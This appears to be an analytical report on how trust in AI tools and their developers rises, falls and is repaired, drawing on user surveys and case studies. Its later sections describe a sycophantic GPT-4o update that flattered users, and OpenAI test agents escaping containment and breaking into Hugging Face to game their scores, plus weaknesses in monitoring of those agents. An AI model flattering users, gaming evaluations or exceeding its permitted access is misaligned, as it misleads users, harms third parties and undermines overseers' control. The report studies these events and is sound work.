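In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 computer science students in San Diego as they learned to use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. The students rated their agreement with the same six statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before a lecture on Copilot, straight after it, and again after a ten-day project using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. The table shows the average ratings for four of the statements.

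| Statement, in short | Before lecture | After lecture | After project |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust Copilot overall | 2.96 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| I know how it will behave next time | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.83 |
| Its output is as good as a very competent person's | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| I believe its output even when unsure it is correct | 2.42 | 2.49 | 2.55 |

Shah and colleagues report that trust rose on average, but neither change in overall trust was statistically significant. The students' sense that they could predict the tool grew most, and Mayer and colleagues treat predictability as different from trust. The last statement comes closest to their definition of trust because it concerns accepting output without checking it. Agreement with that statement hardly changed.

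The averages hide many rises and falls in individual students' trust. After the project, 39% of students said their trust had risen since it began and 37% said it had fallen. Of those whose trust rose, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. So experience did change trust, but the students had different experiences or noticed different parts of them. This is compatible with the prediction that good experience builds trust, because that prediction does not cover bad experience.

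*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports on students and staff at a German technical institute, surveyed three times over about six months. The share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. On an eight-point scale, the average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 and then slipped to 4.9, while the rating of how safely it handles data fell from 5.9 to 5.5 and then to 4.9.

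If that divergence is real, it is bad for AI developers. Data safety depends on the company that runs the tool, so people may be learning to rely on the tool while growing warier of the company.

The evidence for it is thin, though. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, with some people dropping out and others joining, and Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If we treat the first and last waves as separate samples, the rise in reliability is about two standard errors, which is borderline, and the fall in data safety is about 1.7, which could well be chance. The share of students also rose from 43% to 61%, so part of the change may be due to the different mix of participants.

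A higher rating also doesn't show that the AI had earned it, because a wrong answer feels like a good experience when nobody catches the error. On the hardest of the study's four maths problems, only 48% of answers were correct, and participants' belief in their solutions exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

### Letting an agent work alone

People risk nothing by saying on a questionnaire that they trust a machine, so it helps to look at what they let it do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code for its users. At the time, it asked permission before each action unless the user switched to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

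Anthropic takes the gradual climb as a sign that trust accumulates. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A likely reason is that someone who approves each step in advance seldom needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble. If so, these users have partly replaced one kind of supervision with another and are less vulnerable than the approval figures alone suggest. Mistakes in code are also fairly easy to find and undo. In a separate sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, fewer than 1% appeared irreversible.

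The rise in automatic approval might not involve anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use automatic approval and 80 never do. If all 20 stay but 50 of the others quit before their 750th session, the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50). Anthropic has the records to remove this problem by comparing each long-standing user's late sessions with the same person's early ones. Anthropic also acknowledges that some users may have taken a while to find the setting.

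Later figures will be even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, apparently often out of habit, and that an automated check has since replaced step-by-step approval as the default on most plans.

### What programmers tell Stack Overflow

Programmers have used AI at work longer and more heavily than people in most other professions. In annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026).

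Developers' trust in AI fell while the tools were getting better. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to Shein (2025), in *Stack Overflow*, so net trust fell from +12 to −13 percentage points.

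Respondents often complained about code that was almost right, and most spent more time than they had expected fixing what AI wrote. A nearly correct program can take longer to fix than an obviously broken one, because the fault is harder to find. Programmers may also have started giving AI harder jobs, in which case a better tool could still have failed more often. Either way, they were reacting to evidence about the AI's ability.

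Our World in Data points out that the survey's respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see it. This bias could grow over time. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents visited less for simple questions. Responses also fell from about 49,000 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. If the programmers happiest with AI stop visiting first, measured trust will fall even if nobody trusts AI any less.

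Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that the share of respondents with some trust in AI's output recovered from 31% to more than 87%. Most of that increase is probably due to new wording, since the earlier question was about accuracy.

| Answer in 2026 | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
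| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

The most popular answer hardly describes trust under Mayer and colleagues' definition, because checking removes most of the risk. A programmer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose it without having changed their mind. General attitudes give a better comparison. More than 70% of respondents felt positive about AI tools in 2023 and 2024, compared with 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. The decline seems to have stopped, but there is little sign of a recovery.

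Programmers' use of AI fits the cautious reading because they trust it most where they can easily catch a mistake. Among those who develop with it, 67% generate code in areas they already know and 61% look for bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

Users may be less careful about when to trust AI within a single piece of work. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched participants build features with AI. The engineers trusted security-critical code about as much as routine code. None of those who did the coding tasks mentioned security in their first request to the AI, even when they had just described the relevant danger in the interview. The sample is small, but the pattern is worrying for incremental trust-building because users may not notice when the stakes rise.

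### Apologies and explanations from machines

A machine that lets someone down can apologise or explain itself. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested an explanation on 38 people who played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help. Half the players saw only the message "I'm busy", while the others were told that the robot first had to help someone out of the building. In both versions, the robot was available again after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was the same.

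| Trust in the robot (1 to 10) | Before refusal | Just after | End of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, but players who received it later regained nearly all the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half. The robot's later help probably contributed to the recovery in both groups. An excuse may help mainly once the other party starts behaving well again, because people can then see the refusal as an exception.

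Results from a longer questionnaire, which players completed before and after the game, were much less encouraging. Trust fell by 5.8 points out of 100 among those who received the explanation and 6.4 among those who did not. Webb and colleagues stress that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size. The explanation also differs from an apology for real wrongdoing, because leaving a fire to rescue someone isn't obviously wrong. Players couldn't see the rescue, so a robot that invented one would presumably have regained as much trust.

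Other experiments don't clearly show which response repairs trust best. Webb and colleagues cite a recent review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations by robots, which found mixed results. They also describe work by Sebo and colleagues, in which an apology helped when people attributed a robot's error to a lack of competence, as it does between humans. In a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, blaming an outside cause repaired trust best and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it worst. When Esterwood and Robert had a robot fail repeatedly, none of the four responses fully restored trust.

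In an experiment by Pareek and colleagues, which Bappy and colleagues summarise, updating the model restored trust in an AI system most effectively, while denial tended to deepen distrust. Denial worked quite well for people accused of dishonesty when nobody could prove the charge, but a user whose program crashes can see that it failed.

Updating a model resembles the demanding reforms that organisations use to repair trust. A chatbot's apology takes almost no effort, and the same model can make the same mistake in the next conversation and apologise just as politely. Only the company can change the model, so a quick and honest fix is evidence about the company as well as the product, if users know that someone made the fix.

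### From ChatGPT to OpenAI

ChatGPT's net trust in the United States was 18.0 in spring 2026, according to Laughlin, while OpenAI's was about 9. The gap may exist simply because Americans know the product better than its maker, not because they trust it twice as much. Only 55% of adults either trusted or distrusted OpenAI. Laughlin gives no such figure for ChatGPT, so we can't compare the two directly, but we can work out how much of the gap recognition might explain.

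If every American had an opinion of OpenAI and they divided in the same proportions as those who have one now, its net trust would be 9/0.55, or about 16. Greater recognition alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap, even in this extreme case. It could if the people who know only the product are unusually well disposed. Suppose 80% of adults have a view of ChatGPT, and the 55% who also have a view of OpenAI rate both alike. The remaining 25% would produce the whole gap if 17% of adults were in this group and trusted ChatGPT, and 8% were in it and distrusted ChatGPT. That is quite plausible, because someone who likes a chatbot but has never noticed who makes it has probably also missed most of the bad news about the industry.

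People may trust ChatGPT but have no view of OpenAI. Their trust in the product would then not have extended to the company, but none of them would have judged the company less trustworthy. Alternatively, many people may know both and think less of the company. Average ratings for the two brands can't distinguish these explanations, but a table of how the same people rated each brand could.

Figures from Japan suggest that the connection between ChatGPT and OpenAI is weak for many users. Between April 2025 and April 2026, the share of people who said they used ChatGPT rose by 15.7 percentage points, while the share who said they used OpenAI rose by only 9.1. ChatGPT is an OpenAI product, so many of the new users apparently didn't think of themselves as using OpenAI.

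People who use AI seem more likely to know who makes it. The share of Americans with no opinion of a given brand is roughly 20 points higher among those who don't use AI than among those who do. A popular product may therefore first bring its maker name recognition, which can lead to distrust as well as trust. Trust can also pass from maker to model, as it may have done from Google to Gemini.

It can also be hard to say who the maker is. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, sells Copilot, but the models that write the code come from OpenAI and other developers. A student who comes to like Copilot might think better of any of these companies, or of none.

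### What a model's behaviour suggests about its maker

A model's correct answer is mainly evidence of ability. Users could learn something about what the company wants from other kinds of behaviour, if they see that behaviour as the company's choice.

When a chatbot praises a hopeless business plan, many users will enjoy the praise and think no further. A user who recognises it as flattery has to decide what caused it. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like praise, so a model can learn to flatter without anyone intending it. That would be a breach of competence, whereas tuning the model to flatter so that customers keep their subscriptions would be a breach of integrity. The user would see the same answer in either case.

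Candour about mistakes should make users more confident in a model's honesty, though it may lower their opinion of its ability. A model that points out its own unnoticed error makes itself look less capable, so the admission is better evidence of honesty than another correct answer would be. But a company can train its model to admit arithmetic mistakes and still keep quiet about the company's own failures, so users shouldn't infer much about the company's candour from the model's.

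Pushing purchases is the hardest behaviour to excuse, because the company obviously benefits. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the cheapest suitable running shoes, and it recommends a more expensive pair from a firm that pays the chatbot's maker. Suppose also that a company that puts users first would let this happen by mistake in 1% of such conversations, and one that puts sales first would do it in 30%. A user who starts at even odds and learns of the payment should then see about a 3% chance that the company puts users first. An unbiased recommendation would raise that chance from 50% to only 59%. A user who never learns of the payment may be grateful for the biased recommendation.

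These inferences all require people to think about the company behind the model, but users may instead treat the model as having a character of its own. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, players who received the explanation rated the robot's integrity higher after the game than before it, although the robot was following a script. Neither these players nor the students who used Copilot answered questions about the companies involved, so the two studies can't show whether a machine's conduct affects trust in its maker. A direct test would vary a model's behavior and then measure trust in the company.

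More than a third of Shah and colleagues' students said that Copilot needs a competent programmer beside it, and some said that its results depend on good prompts. Students who believe this can reasonably take much of the credit when a project works, which leaves less for Copilot and its maker. None of the most common reasons for trusting Copilot more concerned the company, though the survey asked only about the tool. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found that Reddit users mentioned companies more when explaining distrust than when explaining trust. If that pattern holds generally, makers get a larger share of the blame for a bad model than of the praise for a good one.

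Laughlin's survey suggests the same. Among US adults, 31% agreed that AI companies are making information easier to access, and 31% agreed that they put profit ahead of the public good. A satisfied user may see a good product only as a way for the company to make money.

### When a new version takes over

Theories of trust usually assume that the other party stays the same, which is roughly true of people because they change slowly. But an AI developer can replace a model overnight and keep the name. Even if the new version is better on average, it may be worse for someone who had learned how to use the old one.

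Suppose a lawyer's AI model gets 5 in every 100 citations wrong but marks four of those five as doubtful. The lawyer learns to check only the marked ones, so one wrong citation reaches the court. A new version gets only 2 in 100 wrong but marks neither. If the lawyer still checks only marked citations, both wrong ones reach the court, so the lawyer's trust has become more dangerous even though the model is more accurate.

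The earlier updating model shows how such changes limit the confidence a user can gain from a long record. In this example, a user starts at even odds that a model is reliable and has 20 dealings with each version, all without a failure. An unreliable version would fail in 5% of dealings. Each release has a one in five chance of being so different for this user's purposes that the earlier record no longer applies and the odds of its being reliable are even again. The user's confidence eventually levels off at about 94% just before each release and drops to about 85% just after. More years of good service don't raise it further, because most of the record comes from models that no longer exist.

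People, or at least Claude Code's heaviest users, don't seem to rebuild their trust from scratch with each new model. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic notes that this growth was smooth across model releases, whereas improvements in capability alone should have produced jumps. If users had been wary of each new model at first, the stretches might have shortened for a while after every release. Users may have trusted the product, or the company's record of releasing models that work. But these stretches are only the longest one in a thousand turns, and the number of users was growing fast. Each new model's greater capability could also have lengthened the stretches while users' caution shortened them, hiding both effects.

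The company, its testing and its willingness to warn people about changes continue from one version to the next. Users therefore deal with the developer at each release in a way they don't in an ordinary conversation. Someone who has had thousands of good conversations across six releases has seen the developer handle six changes. If a careless developer would spoil one release in five and a careful one would never spoil any, six good releases raise the probability that the developer is careful from 0.5 to only 0.79.

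After a bad episode, a company will want the public to see its new model as a fresh start, as OpenAI presumably did when it withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025. After a good year, it will want the old model's record to count toward the new one. If the old version stays available for a few months, users can compare the two themselves instead of relying on the company's account. A lawyer, for example, can run both models on the same brief and see which citations each one flags.

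## What happened to trust after AI developers' failures?

Since 2025, AI developers have had several public failures that could be used to test the predictions about breach and repair. Four of them differ in what people thought had gone wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered its users. In August, it withdrew GPT-4o without warning. Early in 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

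No pollster seems to have set out to measure trust before and after any of these events, so we know much more about how the companies responded than about whether the responses worked.

### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. People who asked ChatGPT about their plans expected a fairly honest answer, but the new version praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat (2025), even supported delusions. OpenAI's staff watched the reaction over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

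OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company admitted that it "fell short" and said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin".

Three days later, OpenAI published a second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company explained that it trains a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the part of the scoring that limited flattery.

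In the second post, OpenAI also explained why nobody stopped the launch. Its launch checks did not include a test for flattery, although its published rules for its models discouraged flattery and its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call".

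In its second, longer explanation, OpenAI mostly admitted to incompetence. But a sceptic could say that OpenAI heard the testers' warning and still chose the version that customers liked. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a post on OpenAI's own forum, a user saw a breach of integrity, calling the flattery manipulation and complaining that nobody was accountable for it. Willison, who was delighted with the second explanation, saw a breach of competence. He called the problem a personality bug and compared the explanation to a good report on a service outage. The forum user was responding to the first, shorter explanation, though, so the longer one might have changed their mind.

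OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Outsiders can check whether the announcements appear, but they can't check the more important promise, because they can't see whether a tester's doubts have ever stopped a launch.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of flattering answers had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on questions designed to bring out flattery. Gillespie and Dietz recommend this kind of evaluation as the last stage of repairing trust, but OpenAI designed and scored the test itself.

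Later events can also discredit an explanation. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* lists the flattering model as the first of at least three separate failures in how OpenAI trains its models to behave, and argues that GPT-4o kept harming people after the company withdrew the update. Someone who sees such a pattern will no longer accept that the April update was an isolated mistake.

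### The same model taken away

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most tests, so the protest that followed had little to do with the company's general ability. Users had expected OpenAI to ask or warn them before taking away something they depended on.

Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai concluded that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from people already discussing the removal, so they can't show how many other users minded.

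The protesters' complaint was about benevolence. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o and agreed to bring it back for paying customers. He soon called the sudden removal a mistake and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired the model.

That promise was specific enough to check. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. In 2025 it had given software developers three months' notice before withdrawing GPT-4.5 from the service they use to build products. People can disagree about what counts as plenty of notice, but someone who believed the promise could reasonably have hoped for more.

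OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. However, only paying customers could choose it, and ChatGPT offered them newer models first. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. That small minority probably included most of the people who felt betrayed in August.

Others thought OpenAI was wrong to offer such a model at all. At least eight states have sued the company over harm to children and adults, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The states argue that ChatGPT pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving the model. From the states' point of view, a caring company might well withdraw a chatbot that lonely people had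 come to love. OpenAI could hardly have satisfied both groups, but it could have given the people who would miss GPT-4o more time and help.

### When agents broke into another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Some of the agents escaped the closed system meant to contain them and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for information that would improve their scores. OpenAI took several days to notice, although the public had some reason to expect that a developer could contain a model it was testing, or would at least notice quickly if it couldn't.

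Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers on 21 July. Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law required OpenAI to disclose this. New state laws in California and New York require reports only of incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the immediate harm here was limited.

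The disclosure therefore counts in OpenAI's favour, but perhaps only slightly. The victim had already gone to the police and was investigating, so a company that cared only about its reputation might also have confessed before somebody else traced the attack.

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the agents had resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not intend, to get through hard tasks. One would hope to see this kind of revision in a real diagnosis, since a company that settles on an explanation in the first week will often be wrong.

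OpenAI also let outsiders examine the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, they spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, most often to learn how the test was scored. The investigators took no payment. They received about 1,300 records of what agents had done and reasoned, and Greenblatt calls this access an excellent precedent.

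The investigators and OpenAI had agreed to limit the inquiry to the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week, although related behaviour had begun in May and continued after that week. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's plans to put things right. Critics objected that an inquiry could not be fully independent if its terms were agreed with the company under investigation.

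The outsiders explained why the agents had misbehaved, but to judge whether to trust OpenAI, the public also needed to know what its managers had known beforehand and why they had accepted the risk. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. If managers had good reason to expect a break-in, it looks less like an engineering failure and more like a decision to put other people's computers at risk.

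Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue OpenAI and called instead for "radical transparency", meaning complete records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). As further amends, he wanted $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

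Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes, that OpenAI had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Pausing is a far bigger sacrifice than apologizing for a company racing its rivals, but outsiders had to take Altman's word that OpenAI had paused.

In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months. In October, Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reported weaknesses in the company's oversight of its own agents as of 21 July.

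A week after that, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a new system with several layers of automated checks and a human response. The company said it now monitored every evaluation of its most capable models. Rein and Kaufman had not tested these changes, so their work can't show whether the changes succeeded.

### California's answer

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone reports that the suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues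 OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

California accuses OpenAI of a breach of integrity, while OpenAI describes a technical problem. Its spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In August, OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026). The phrase may be accurate, but it shifts attention from what OpenAI did to what the technology can do.

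Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, but it also cites two of the company's own publications, one about weaknesses in its monitoring and one about the difficulty of supervising more capable models. The accusation could still be fair, since a company can disclose a lot and leave out the worst parts. But other developers will have noticed that OpenAI's candour gave the state evidence to use in court.

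Suppose that admitting a failure costs a company 10, and that being exposed after hiding it costs 30. The company does better to admit the failure if the chance of exposure is above one in three. If an admission also leads to a lawsuit costing another 10, that threshold rises to two in three. A court could offset this by reducing penalties for companies that come forward, as a court did when it fined Severn Trent Water.

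A lawsuit can also obtain information that a voluntary inquiry can't. By September, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) had served OpenAI with a subpoena, which legally requires it to supply information. If the case goes to trial, the public may learn what managers knew before July. This disclosure could be either better or much worse for OpenAI's reputation than any report it commissions.

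### A safety promise rewritten

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep its safety measures ahead of their dangers. It replaced the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. TIME reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay if it believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

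Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. If careful companies paused alone, the less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would encourage rules binding every developer, but few had come. It replaced the old promise with a published safety plan, a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances.

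Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. A promise to pause is hardly needed when pausing is easy. This one was valuable because it suggested Anthropic would pause even if rivals pressed on, but the company gave it up because of that competition. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

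Whether this was a breach depends on what people expected. Earlier versions of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, and OpenAI had added a similar exception to its framework in April 2025. People who had read Anthropic's full policy would have known about the exception, but those who knew the policy only from headlines had good reason to think Anthropic had promised to stop.

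Some invented numbers can illustrate how much the change should affect trust. Suppose that a company that meant such a promise would still drop it under heavy competition 60% of the time, and an insincere one 95% of the time. For someone who starts at even odds, dropping the promise lowers the probability that the company was sincere to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.95), or about 39%. Keeping it would have raised the probability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%. On these figures, the change is only modest evidence of insincerity, but Anthropic lost a rare opportunity to give strong evidence of its integrity.

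The company gave its reasons openly but did not apologise, because it did not accept that it had done anything wrong. It was still publishing risk reports in August 2026. Outsiders can easily check whether a report has been published, but it is harder for them to check whether it is complete. The company can also disclose a danger in a report without being obliged to act on it, so a critic who wanted the pause back would not regard the reports as full amends.

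### How the responses compare

The table compares each company's response with the stages of repair that Gillespie and Dietz recommend.

| Failure | Acknowledgement | Diagnosis | Checkable reform | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | Within days | Detailed, by OpenAI | Announcements of updates | OpenAI's own test |
| Removal of GPT-4o | Within about a day | No published inquiry | Model restored, notice promised | Notice of 15 days |
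| Break-in at Hugging Face | Five days after the victim's announcement | By OpenAI, with a limited outside inquiry | Reports of misaligned behaviour | Outside test of the old monitoring system |
| Dropped safety promise | Reasons given, no breach admitted | No outside inquiry | Regular risk reports | Outside review in some circumstances |

The companies did best at the early steps. A chief executive can admit a mistake within hours, and restoring an old model takes little more than a decision. The companies allowed independent diagnosis much less often. OpenAI did so only after the failure that had harmed another company and involved the police, and the inquiry did not cover decisions by OpenAI's managers.

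Almost every step in the table was voluntary. Bachmann and colleagues argue that people give a company more credit for controls it adopts freely, so these steps could help OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company can also abandon a voluntary reform whenever it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic had just shown. Siemens could not dismiss its outside monitor when the scandal faded, and no AI developer in these four episodes accepted anything comparable.

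### What the polls can't tell us

The Reddit study by Pessianzadeh and colleagues is the closest thing to a before-and-after measure of trust for the flattering update. It covers posts up to two months after the update and found no lasting change in the balance between trust and distrust. Keen users of AI would have heard about the flattery, so a lasting collapse in their trust should have been visible. But the posts concern generative AI as a whole, so the study could easily have missed a drop in trust in OpenAI alone.

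According to Morning Consult, OpenAI's net trust among Americans fell only about 0.8 points more than the average AI brand's between April 2025 and spring 2026, although OpenAI removed GPT-4o and later retired it during that period. The first reading may have been taken just before or just after the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, so it is unclear whether the figure covers that episode too.

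A national poll would probably have missed the anger over GPT-4o. Net trust is the percentage of people who trust a company minus the percentage who distrust it. If one American adult in 500 had gone from trusting OpenAI to distrusting it, trust would have fallen by 0.2 points and distrust would have risen by 0.2, lowering net trust by only 0.4 points. To measure how the protesters' trust changed, someone would have had to survey them before August 2025, and nobody had a reason to.

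Anthropic's net trust rose slightly over the same year, and the later reading came shortly after the company changed its safety policy. This doesn't show that the public forgave the change, because most Americans had no opinion of Anthropic and few of the others can have read its policy. The company's refusal to loosen its limits on military use was also widely reported in the same week. The refusal might have raised some people's opinion of Anthropic by more than the dropped promise lowered it.

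Morning Consult's published series ends too early to show whether the break-in at Hugging Face affected opinion. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September. By the first days of October, the figures were 46% and 45%, a 10-point rise in net favourability. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, that rise would be a little over twice its standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

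These polls don't show that trust was repaired. Both came after the break-in, so they can't show whether opinion fell in July, or by how much. Their questions were also about AI, not OpenAI. Navigator's respondents were hearing both good and bad news about AI, and the good news could explain October's more favourable view.

Publication dates can also make survey findings look like reactions to a failure. In August, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) reported that voters in closely contested districts disliked AI companies and their leaders. The report came out a month after the break-in, but its file of poll results is dated 1 July, before the attack. The day after Navigator's report, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported that people trusted AI's makers even less than AI. Earlier surveys had found much the same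 gap, so the break-in may not have caused it.

YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) surveyed Americans on 13 November, three days before California sued. If YouGov asks the question again, the two results could be used to compare trust before and after the lawsuit, but not before and after the break-in, which had already happened by the first survey.

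Meanwhile, people kept using AI. In a study of where Americans get information, AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, while scepticism about AI continued. ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattering update to about 800 million that October. We can't tell from either increase whether OpenAI repaired trust, since use can grow without it.

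### Did other developers pay for it?

Other companies acted as if they might suffer for OpenAI's failure. Within a week of its disclosure, many had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed, and that OpenAI and Google added their names later. Anthropic did not sign. Dozens of companies, led by Nvidia, also formed an alliance to build open tools for defending against cyberattacks.

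The models that broke into Hugging Face were not open-weight. Companies feared that lawmakers would restrict open models anyway, because open models were only a few months behind and users can sometimes remove their safeguards. US chemical firms had a similar worry after Bhopal and responded with a joint programme. The letter shows what companies expected from the government, which may not reflect what the public thought of the companies.

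OpenAI's defence could make the spillover worse, because if every major lab has the same problem, people have less reason to single out OpenAI and more reason to distrust the whole industry. There is some evidence that the problem is shared. Booth notes that Anthropic disclosed in April that one of its models had gained unauthorised access during internal use, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or at least review the findings. A person who lost trust in Anthropic or Google after reading about these incidents would be reacting partly to those companies' own records, not just to OpenAI's.

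A rival can also gain when users are able to switch. The clearest example came from a separate dispute over military use of AI. On Friday 27 February 2026, hours after the Trump administration cut ties with Anthropic over the company's limits on such use, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that almost four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday as on Friday. US downloads of Claude rose by 37% on Friday and by another 51% on Saturday, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

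These figures measure behaviour over a weekend, and many people who deleted ChatGPT may have been making a political point. But they suggest that users can quickly punish a developer by switching to a rival with much the same product, which residents beside a data centre can't do. They also suggest that users respond to what they hear about, since Claude reached the top of the charts only four days after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

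## What measurements would show whether the account is right?

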